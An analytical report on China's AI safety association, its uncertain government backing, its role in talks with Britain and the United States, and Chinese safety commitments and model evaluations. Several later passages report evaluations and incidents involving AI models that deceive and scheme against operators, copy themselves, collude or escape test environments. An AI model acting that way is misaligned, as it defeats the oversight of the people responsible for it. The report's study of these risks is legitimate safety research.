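She argued that more people can find a model's flaws if it is open to inspection, and that developers can then fix them sooner. She accepted that open source carries risks, but worried more about the opacity of some large companies' models. She also wrote that open source fits a Chinese belief in developing AI for the benefit of people.

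Bengio replied on the panel that open source also lets criminals misuse the technology, but he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT. Fu's article includes both points, and her version matches the BBC's.

Bengio makes his case at more length in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He is mostly concerned with "open-weight" models, whose developers release the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running the model, but not the training code or data. He sees real benefits in open weights because they speed up research, including his own group's safety work, and spread power more widely. But once such a model has dangerous abilities, nobody can prevent bad actors from using it, because they can delete the code containing its safety conditions or retrain it. In VinFuture Prize's interview *'AI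 godfather' sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, he warned that terrorists might use models like DeepSeek's for disinformation, cyberattacks or even biological weapons.

Fu and Bengio were partly talking about different dangers. Fu meant flaws that a developer would want to fix, and outside inspection helps with those. Bengio was worried about people who want the dangerous behaviour. A company that finds a flaw in a model on its own servers can correct it for every user, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. How much this matters depends on what the model can do, so open release might be sensible for a weak model and reckless for a much stronger one.

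Yoshua Bengio does not reject openness itself either. In September 2025 he and others published *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which identifies 16 technical challenges in making open-weight models safer. They want researchers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as the weights.

Fu's remarks can reasonably be read as advocacy for Chinese industry. She wrote that Chinese companies mostly favour open source, and in Paris she presented the case for it as the view of China's "academic community and enterprises", according to CISS. Most of the big American companies keep their technology closed, so her complaint about opacity applied mainly to China's competitors. DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks before. In *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, a news report on the panel, Zhao gave DeepSeek as the example of what Fu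 was defending. Some people in Washington also see open models as a source of Chinese industrial power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* is subtitled "How China's Open AI Strategy Reinforces Its Industrial Dominance".

But the exchange can equally be read as an ordinary scientific dispute, since each side accepted part of the other's case. Open release also has backers outside China, such as Meta, whose Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model. And an argument can be correct even if it serves an industry's interests.

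A bigger problem is that Fu's position is hard to reconcile with the association's own programme. The founding initiative says the international community should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which is very difficult once a developer has published the weights. Neither the initiative nor Fu's article addresses this conflict.

### Harsher critics

No prominent security analyst, legislator or European China institute appears to have called the association a mere front. The harsher critics focus on broader subjects, such as the Chinese government's whole idea of AI safety or China's progress in AI.

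Alex Colville makes the sharpest argument of this kind in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He disputes that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging, a belief he finds in the work of Singer, Sheehan and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. His main evidence is the standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. They also list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top.

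A body that helped draft the standards also helped write sample questions that test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed China's AI safety commitments in December 2024 had contributed to the standards. Colville infers that "safety" in those commitments probably refers primarily to the party's political security.

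He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and described the government's efforts to protect traditional cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives.

Colville's evidence is a good reason for foreign institutes to ask what a Chinese partner means by a safety test. It is less damaging to the association itself, because the regulator is not a member and the founding initiative does not mention socialist values. The initiative does propose fighting disinformation and the "manipulation of public opinion", which could easily take on a political meaning in China. Colville also thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

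Sheehan writes that over the past two years or so the regulator has also begun to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. In 2025 two bodies under the regulator published a safety framework that gives considerable attention to extreme risks such as loss of control.

American legislators have concentrated on China's progress in AI. In May 2025 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary. They wanted the American AI safety institute to do more to confront the threat from Chinese AI, including by understanding and predicting China's progress, according to the committee's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025).

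### What other countries' institutes do

The two legislators' request also helps the association's defenders, because it shows that some Americans also want a safety institute to serve national strategy. Every such institute does some diplomacy, and the EU's AI Office takes part in the International Network despite doing almost no research. Like other countries, China wants international rules that suit it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares China's aims with those of the United States, which shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies.

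Canada, France and India used the network form before China did. In AI Frontiers, Singer and his co-authors write that the association follows the approach of the Canadian institute and of INESIA, the French one. If a loose structure proved that a body was only for show, the same would be true of the bodies in those three countries.

This answers complaints about the association's form better than complaints about its substance. Singer and colleagues describe the newer institutes as coalitions with a coordinated mandate, but the association has no staff or budget of its own, and they could not tell what it would do beyond its members' work. The British and American institutes do safety research and test models as well as diplomacy. If the association did similar work, foreign critics would have much less reason to object to its diplomacy.

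## Whether it speaks for the Chinese government

Diplomacy is useful only if a government backs it, and it is unclear how far the Chinese government backs the association. Researchers at Tsinghua University or Shanghai AI Laboratory can compare testing methods with foreign colleagues without committing China to anything, but only the government can promise to warn other countries about an accident or to keep a dangerous model off the market.

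People who want a research partner don't need the association to have a government mandate, and Knight and Singer recommended its experts partly because they are outside the government. People who hope for commitments do need it to have one. The sceptics also disagree about who controls the association, although they rarely say so. Those who call it an instrument of Chinese diplomacy assume that the state directs it, while those who call it a loose list of institutions doubt that anyone is in charge.

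### Evidence of government support

People on the association's own side were the first to claim official backing. Fu Ying, a former vice minister, wrote in February 2025 that it had government support, and Xue Lan said at the launch that it would represent China in talks with foreign institutes. Fu is unlikely to have invented official backing in print, but she no longer held office, and no serving official said the same in public until five months later.

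That official was Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation-driven development at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. At a session the association organised at the World AI Conference in July 2025, he said that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a review of the conference, calls his statement the first public confirmation by an official. Concordia AI knows these institutions well but is not a detached observer, because it had just written a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the association's members.

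Huo's remark shows that the government approves of the association, but little more. He said that the institutions founded it and the government supported them. He did not say that the government had given it a task or that it could act on the government's behalf. He also heads one centre within the NDRC rather than the commission itself.

The same conference also produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposed shared testing platforms and exchanging information about threats. Beijing kept a similar distance from this plan, which came out under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government. Concordia AI could not tell which government bodies would carry it out.

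It is still not publicly known which ministry, if any, is responsible for the association, and the clues point to several. Huo's position suggests the NDRC, but two of the eight members, CAICT and CCID, sit under the industry ministry. Xue has chaired an expert committee under the science ministry, and one of that ministry's vice ministers represented China in Paris in 2025. Fu made her career in the foreign ministry, which relies heavily on outside experts. Asia Society names Xue's institute at Tsinghua, where Fu is honorary dean, as one of the ministry's sources of advice.

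Perhaps several ministries agreed to the association but none is responsible for it. That would fit Patrick Zhang's suspicion that the government had not yet decided on its approach to AI safety. A foreign institute that signed an agreement with the association would then not know which official to call if a member ignored the agreement.

### The dialogue with Britain

Official talks are a better test than speeches of whether the association speaks for the government, since a government has to choose whom to send. China and Britain held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, three months after the association's launch. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, a director at the British Foreign Office, chaired it. The Chinese side also included officials from the NDRC, the science and industry ministries and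 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The British side included officials from the science and business departments, the Cabinet Office and the embassy.

Sun's *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (2025), an article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that the two delegations discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI and their own policies. They agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance, promote the UN's Global Digital Compact and help developing countries build their capacity. This leaves open whether they discussed catastrophic risks. Concordia AI considers it possible in *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), given Britain's interest in the subject, but the Chinese summary was thin and Britain had not published one.

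Neither account lists the association among the participants, but neither mentions Britain's AI Security Institute either, which weakens the omission as evidence. The British institute, however, is part of the science department, which did take part. The association has no known parent body that could have represented it, though the industry ministry could have represented CAICT and CCID.

A second round may have followed exactly a year later. *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), a notice from the regulatory news service MLex, describes a meeting in Beijing on Wednesday, 20 May 2026. That date does fall on a Wednesday, but the chairs, ministries and topics are the same as in 2025, so the notice could describe a new annual meeting or repeat last year's statement under a new date. Without another account of the meeting, it is safer to treat the second round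 as unconfirmed. This notice doesn't mention the association either.

### The dialogue with the United States

The American talks have moved further. Before 2026 the two governments had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Knight and Singer blame its failure on the mismatched delegations, but Asia Society blames the two sides more equally. It notes that White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. It argues that neither side sent institutions with both technical capacity and authority over advanced models. The dialogue did not continue under the next US president.

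During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on artificial intelligence. Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no similar statement. By July the two sides were planning to talk in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

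On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. They kept export controls on chips out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

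Xi was on a state visit to Washington that week. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that he and Trump agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry kept the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

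Describing the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews. Other countries have safety institutes for this kind of work, so a Chinese counterpart would be an obvious participant.

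But the Chinese public summary did not mention testing. A week after the speech, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xiao Qian, Fu Ying's deputy at Tsinghua's security studies centre, had complained in early September that Beijing had not set out a clear public agenda, leaving Washington to shape much of the discussion.

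Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue was held as a separate meeting.

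The association has no visible role in any of this. Xiao's proposals are perhaps the most interesting evidence, because she works for Fu. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, and emergency contact points between "relevant agencies". She credits the International Dialogues on AI Safety and other track 2 talks (meetings of experts who do not formally represent their governments) with having already covered many of the technical issues. She does not mention the association, perhaps because few of her readers would know the name, but a proposal for a working group on testing would have been a natural place to bring it up.

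The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does not lead the talks either. Bessent runs them from the Treasury, which has little experience with AI. Asia Society considers CAISI indispensable to any serious discussion of testing, but politically awkward as a formal counterpart, partly because it also assesses Chinese models. Its position in Washington is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for the AI company Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

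A safety institute can belong to a government without having much say in what the government does. But CAISI is a government body, so its staff could join a delegation as American officials. Most of the association's leading figures are professors, and they would need someone in Beijing to appoint them.

### Which Chinese bodies could conduct the talks

Asia Society's briefing, published before the September talks, is mainly about what Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are usually not the people who can decide policy. China has no body with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. The table lists the briefing's description of the main Chinese bodies alongside their known role in official talks.

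| Chinese body | Strengths and limits, according to Asia Society | Known part in official AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Represents China abroad, but lacks technical capacity and the rank to direct other ministries | Led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024 and in the talks with Britain in 2025 |
| Commerce ministry | Has export controls and trade tools, but more powerful bodies can step in on sensitive cases | Announced the AI talks under the trade mechanism in September 2026 |
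| NDRC | Coordinates planning and investment, but pays little attention to the safety of frontier models | Took part in the talks with Britain |
| Cyberspace Administration | Clears generative AI services for public use and regulates algorithms and data | Took part in the talks with Britain |
| Industry ministry | Sets industrial policy and technical standards | Took part in the talks with Britain |
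| Science ministry | Funds research and shapes innovation policy | Took part in the talks with Britain |
| Ministries of state security and public security | Have strong expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence | None announced |
| The association | Brings together experts on frontier risk, but has no formal negotiating authority | None announced |

Even the ministries at the top of the table may not be able to deliver what they promise. Asia Society warns that formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most, and points to more senior officials who do, such as Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the party commission above the internet regulator, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees trade negotiations with the United States. The association's lack of authority is not unusual, since the foreign ministry could not order the army or the planning commission to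 follow an agreement either.

The briefing gives the association a supporting role. It describes the association's convening figures as the "likeliest source of the working-level technical expertise and trust" that a government channel will need, and recommends that American officials seek them out instead of dealing only with ministries. Any agreement would also need input from the association, CAISI and the companies that build the models. But because CAISI is an agency and the association is a network, the two governments could find it hard to designate them as formal counterparts.

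Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to concentrate its testing of frontier models in a smaller group of the association's members and give that group real powers. This would help the talks, but it could leave the association with less to do, because a foreign institute could deal directly with Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT if either received a government mandate.

### Whether a new organisation has taken its place

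Patrick Zhang has suggested that Beijing may also have lost interest in the association. Soon after the internet regulator released its new safety framework in September 2025, he wrote in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that a planned international organisation was "set to replace" the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. He expected the regulator to concentrate on rules at home while the new organisation represented China and its allies abroad, including at the UN.

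Zhang was writing about what became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). At the time, it was little more than an announcement by Premier Li Qiang, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai and no timetable. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, so his prediction can now be compared with the result.

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to promote cooperation on AI and ensure that the technology is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Apart from China, the founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. None of these nine countries belongs to the International Network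 of safety institutes.

The speeches around WAICO's founding were mostly about development. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. In the same speech he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Xiao writes that some people in Washington see WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chain for AI data centres. If they are right, WAICO is more about competing for allies than testing models.

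WAICO has 29 member states, so it cannot speak for China alone, and nothing in its reported aims suggests that it will evaluate models. It therefore cannot be China's counterpart to the British or Japanese safety institute, and Zhang's comparison of it with the British, French and American institutes does not work. The association has not disappeared either, since it organised a closed-door dialogue on frontier safety in the same month that WAICO was created. One workshop is weak evidence that the association is active, but it would have had little reason to hold the workshop if Beijing had replaced it.

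Zhang was closer to the truth about political weight. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement on behalf of the Chinese government, and Xi praised the organisation in front of the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. The association's best evidence of political backing is one sentence from the director of a centre at the planning commission. Wang's signature also shows what Beijing does when it wants everyone to know that a body has its authority.

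### What would settle the question

A public decision by the State Council or a ministry would largely settle whether the association speaks for the Chinese government, if it named a supervising ministry and gave the association a defined task. Beijing may never publish one. The answer might become clear sooner through the dialogue with Washington, because China has to decide who will receive American alerts and who will discuss model testing. If it gives either job to the association, foreign governments can treat the association as authorised at least for that job. If it chooses individual members instead, the association is probably just a convenient way to meet them.

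The makeup of the Chinese delegation would be harder to interpret. Asia Society plans to watch for Zeng Yi, but he could attend as the head of Beijing-AISI, which is not a member of the association. It would be more informative if a Chinese ministry publicly endorsed a written agreement between the association and a foreign institute, or if China tried to join the International Network in the association's name. Beijing could also set up a national institute and give it the authority that the association lacks.

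## Whether it does safety work or changes what Chinese developers do

A network without official authority can still reduce risk if it tests models well or persuades developers to be more careful. The association does no testing itself, and in June 2025 Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would take on any domestic work. Three of its members, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, had already tested models, though the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. Some tests checked whether a model's answers would hurt China's image, and others checked whether it could give advice on making dangerous chemicals.

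The association's members were testing models before it existed and would probably have continued without it. It makes a difference only if it leads them to do more testing or gets developers to act on what they find.

### Capacity compared with the British and American institutes

Britain's institute began with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues. The British and American institutes both test models from domestic companies. They also do research, for example on "safety cases", which are a developer's structured arguments that its system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

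| | The association | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A consortium, with no clear sign that it is a government office | Part of the science department; not a regulator | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Staff | Outsiders found none of its own by October 2025 | More than 100 full-time at its founding | Government employees |
| Budget | Outsiders found none of its own by October 2025 | £50 million a year at its founding | Comes through NIST |
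| Model testing | None, but several members test models | Yes, including for cyber and biological risks | Yes, including for cyber and biological risks |
| Access to developers | No known power to demand it | Through companies based in Britain | Through companies based in the United States |

DigiChina, the source for the association's legal status, also says that the state supervises all the association's members. The comparison is a little unfair to China, because Shanghai AI Laboratory and the universities have their own researchers and computers. Even so, AI Frontiers judged in October 2025 that China's AI safety field as a whole was far less mature than the American one, in both policy and technical work. Nobody at the association is known to have the power to direct the members' researchers the way the head of a government institute can direct staff.

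### The safety commitments of July 2025

The clearest product of the association is a set of voluntary promises for Chinese AI companies. It released CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) on 26 July 2025, at a session it hosted during the World AI Conference. Companies that sign promise to do seven things:

1. Appoint a person and a team responsible for safety, set baselines for risk, and manage risks throughout a model's development and use, with suitable precautions for open-source releases.
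2. Red-team models before releasing or updating them, which means attacking them deliberately to find faults, and check that large models are reliable in fields such as medicine, finance and law.
3. Protect training data from tampering and customers' data from leaks.
4. Monitor their hardware and software for weaknesses and prepare for security incidents.
5. Publish their safety measures, along with their models' abilities, limits and risks.
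6. Do research on frontier safety and assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations.
7. Join international exchanges on safety and help the public learn to use AI.

The framework is mostly an update of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which 17 companies, including Baidu and Huawei, had signed the previous December. CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat and also led the work on the new version. Representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID joined CAICT for the release. The association put its name on a project that CAICT, one of its members, had already started, and it is hard to say what else the association contributed.

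Concordia AI compared the two versions and found the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth was originally about advancing frontier safety research. In the new version, companies also promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to pay closer attention to abuse in high-risk situations. But the drafters removed the earlier examples, AI agents and embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), and did not define the frontier risks. The seventh commitment, on international exchange, is new.

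The framework is weakest on thresholds. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not commit companies to defining levels of risk that would trigger protective measures. The first commitment calls only for "realistic" baselines, which each company sets for itself, and the framework specifies no consequence if a model exceeds them. The fields listed for testing are ordinary commercial ones, so a company could keep all seven commitments without checking whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, unless it interprets the sixth broadly.

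Five more companies had signed by the time of the release: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is a leading developer of frontier models. Their signatures may still be useful, since phone makers put AI in front of many people, but they do little about catastrophic risk. The 22 signatories also don't cover the whole industry. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. Most of these are probably far from the frontier, though, so it matters more whether the few strongest developers have signed.

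One of those is DeepSeek, which most likely remained a signatory, though accounts conflict. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, counted it among the signatories of December 2024. AI Frontiers later described it as "conspicuously absent from the second round". But Concordia AI looked at the website that CAICT and the alliance launched for the new version, and reported that the five newcomers had joined the original 17, including DeepSeek. Concordia AI's report is better evidence because it draws on the public list of signatories. AI Frontiers may have meant a later follow-up step that companies had not yet signed.

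### Whether the companies have kept their promises

CAICT said in July 2025 that it would put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing. The first disclosures, published on the website, summarised 43 common practices that CAICT had been collecting since March. Concordia AI found these generic and learned little from them about what any particular company did.

A year later, outside reviewers still gave the main Chinese developers very low marks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published that July, gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) a D- each and DeepSeek an F. The institute is an American nonprofit whose chair, Max Tegmark, spoke at the association's launch, so it has no obvious reason to be hostile to the Chinese effort. Such indexes tend to reward companies for publishing what they do, so a developer that tests its models privately may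 score worse than it deserves, but the fifth commitment is a promise to publish.

The grades look less bad next to those of Western companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and xAI in the United States and Mistral in France failed along with DeepSeek. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. Chinese companies are therefore not alone in treating voluntary promises lightly, but the American firms had made more specific promises, so outsiders could tell when the firms abandoned them.

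Some Chinese developers became more cautious in the second half of 2026. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi. No public evidence links any of these decisions to the association. The companies had other reasons to act, including pressure from regulators and a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments.

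The industry alliance has also continued to produce its own promises. Thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate set on the safety of AI agents after the agent OpenClaw made the subject a national concern, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT collected the signatures, and its researchers also worked with two universities to disclose and patch a vulnerability in OpenClaw.

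### CAICT's tests

CAICT would be the natural body to check the promises, because it manages them and tests models. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, describes its tests in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT started its safety benchmark in April 2024. Ding had earlier compared three Chinese safety evaluations and considered CAICT's the best for regular updates, partly because the industry alliance helps it involve companies.

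In July 2025 CAICT rated the safety of 15 models when they write code. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It placed one model in its safest category, three at low risk, nine at medium risk and two at high risk. Its decision to publish such unflattering results suggests that CAICT was not set up only to praise Chinese industry. CAICT also reported that the rate at which one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content rose by 200 percent when testers tried to make it misbehave.

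However, CAICT withheld the models' names in most of its reported results. Customers cannot avoid the two high-risk coding models without knowing which they are, and the developers face no public pressure to fix them. The approach is understandable, since companies might refuse to take part if they expected bad publicity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that CAICT is central to national standards, evaluations and corporate commitments, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies it judges.

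CAICT's work also shows that "safety" in China covers different kinds of risk. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on "sensitive" categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. Researchers at Peking University, another member of the association, found a more conventional fault in the same model. A short question about the distance between two paths in a tree, or strings of random characters, could make R1 reason endlessly. An attacker could exploit such a flaw to waste a provider's computing power.

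CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. The tests cover coding models, development platforms, smartphones and automated security work by agents. One measures how autonomously an AI system can write code, which could help show how close AI is to improving itself. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to register.

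### Shanghai AI Laboratory's warning lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is closer to the British institute's. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. The framework grew out of laboratory director Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law", his argument that safety should advance in step with ability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph.

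The framework covers AI systems that could:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological or chemical weapons;
- persuade and manipulate people;
- carry out AI research without human control;
- deceive their operators and scheme against them;
- copy themselves;
- collude with other AI systems.

The framework sets two kinds of limit for these dangers. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should add safeguards and restrict the model's use. A red line marks a risk that nobody should accept, and crossing it means suspending development or deployment. The association's founding initiative had called in general terms for early warning of dangerous systems, and in this framework one of the association's members worked out what that might involve.

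The two organisations then used the framework to assess 18 Chinese and foreign models and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds. Some reasoning models also crossed it for self-copying or for deception and scheming. No model crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line without more detailed work.

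AI Frontiers called the project a significant step forward because Chinese researchers had previously done little work on strategic deception or AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory used Inspect, the testing software that Britain's institute makes freely available. Sharing software makes it easier for one laboratory to repeat another's tests, though it does not mean the two bodies worked together. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw the findings as a sign that Chinese and Western evaluators were converging in both the risks they study and their methods.

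Clark's judgement holds up fairly well against Alex Colville's argument that "safety" in China primarily means the party's political security. Colville's evidence came mainly from the internet regulator, while Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is about weapons, deception and loss of control, the dangers that worry Western institutes. Colville may be right about the regulator and Clark about the laboratory.

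The framework is only guidance, and no developer has to use it. Concordia AI co-wrote it and supplies much of the public information about it. The reassuring results on cyberattacks are also out of date. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In its report for the first quarter of that year, it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. If the framework has influenced developers, it has done so more on misuse than on loss of control, which worries the association's scientists most.

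### New methods in 2026

The association's members presented further work at a closed-door workshop it organised in July 2026, according to the Institute for AI International Governance. Andrew Yao described a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Human testers are slow and developers release models often, so automation could allow more frequent tests, but somebody then has to check that the evaluator is reliable.

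Yao sorted the dangers of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also wanted tests that other laboratories can repeat. His colleague Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks. Xue Lan spoke about measuring countries' AI capabilities, which is not really a safety subject.

Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model. Maturity models, which are common in software engineering, usually assign an organisation a level based on how reliably it carries out its procedures, and do not test a particular product. Applied to AI, such a model might help fill the gap left by the 43 generic practices, because it could distinguish a company that has a safety team only on paper from one that tests every release. The institute's account does not describe the levels or name any developer that Xu Jia's colleagues have graded.

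### What American visitors heard in Shanghai

The workshop took place during the 2026 World AI Conference, when several analysts from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis were also visiting. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two rather different accounts of Chinese safety work.

Alvin Wang Graylin reports that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome, rather than as a research priority. They were largely unconcerned about loss of control and paid only slightly more attention to the risk of AI helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. People close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information.

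Several of the people Graylin met partly blamed American export controls. They argued that laboratories short of computing power have less to spare for testing and are more likely to cut corners. This is probably partly true, because thorough tests of a large model use a lot of computing power. But the argument also suits companies that want more chips, and they could use any extra chips to train bigger models instead.

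Paul Triolo, who had also attended the previous year's conference and spoke on a panel at this one, was much more impressed. He thinks foreigners may have asked the wrong question when they looked for a single Chinese safety institute, because China was building a network of specialised bodies, as it often does in strategic technologies. He says Shanghai AI Laboratory is building the technical tools for evaluations, while Tsinghua's institute and Zeng Yi's group in Beijing work out which risks to evaluate and what standards to use. Zeng's group has produced a benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench, which covers catastrophic and existential risks, though his Beijing institute is not a member of the association.

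Triolo's best argument is that Shanghai AI Laboratory has expertise in evaluation because it trains large models itself and has learned where they go wrong. An evaluator with only a public version of a model can see what it writes, but not how it changed during training or what happens inside it. The laboratory's OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks. At the conference Zhou described a single process for testing models and agents throughout their development, including how they use software tools.

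Triolo recognises that this strength creates a conflict of interest, because the laboratory develops models, receives government support and operates commercially, and might also judge its competitors. Although the laboratory has much of a national evaluator's skill, he finds little public evidence that it can legally demand to see models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions.

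The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because Graylin was describing the companies and regulators, while Triolo was mostly describing the research institutes. Graylin also noticed that loss of control was gaining attention in some of the safety institutions. A country can have good evaluators and indifferent developers, which is bad for safety if nothing obliges the developers to listen to the evaluators. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar whose views ChinAI summarises, says that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

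Graylin's description of the regulators may already need updating. In September 2026 The Straits Times reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried researchers at Anthropic, and TC260 issued its warning about AI outrunning human control the same month. Officials are now paying attention to loss of control, but a warning in a safety framework does not require companies to test for it, and Graylin's point about the companies depends on what the government makes them do.

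### What would settle the question

The strongest evidence that the association changes what Chinese developers do would be a case in which one delayed or changed a release because an association member had found a dangerous ability in the model. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 would count if the company showed that such a finding was the reason for it. Developers in China and elsewhere rarely explain their decisions this openly, so outsiders may have to rely on less direct evidence.

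CAICT could provide evidence of whether the commitments work by publishing its 2026 test results with the models' names, including those that did badly, and by reporting what each of the 22 signatories has done. If DeepSeek also published tests for weapons-related abilities and loss of control before its next big open release, that would suggest the commitments had some effect, particularly if it used Shanghai AI Laboratory's warning lines. Another strong release without such tests would suggest the opposite.

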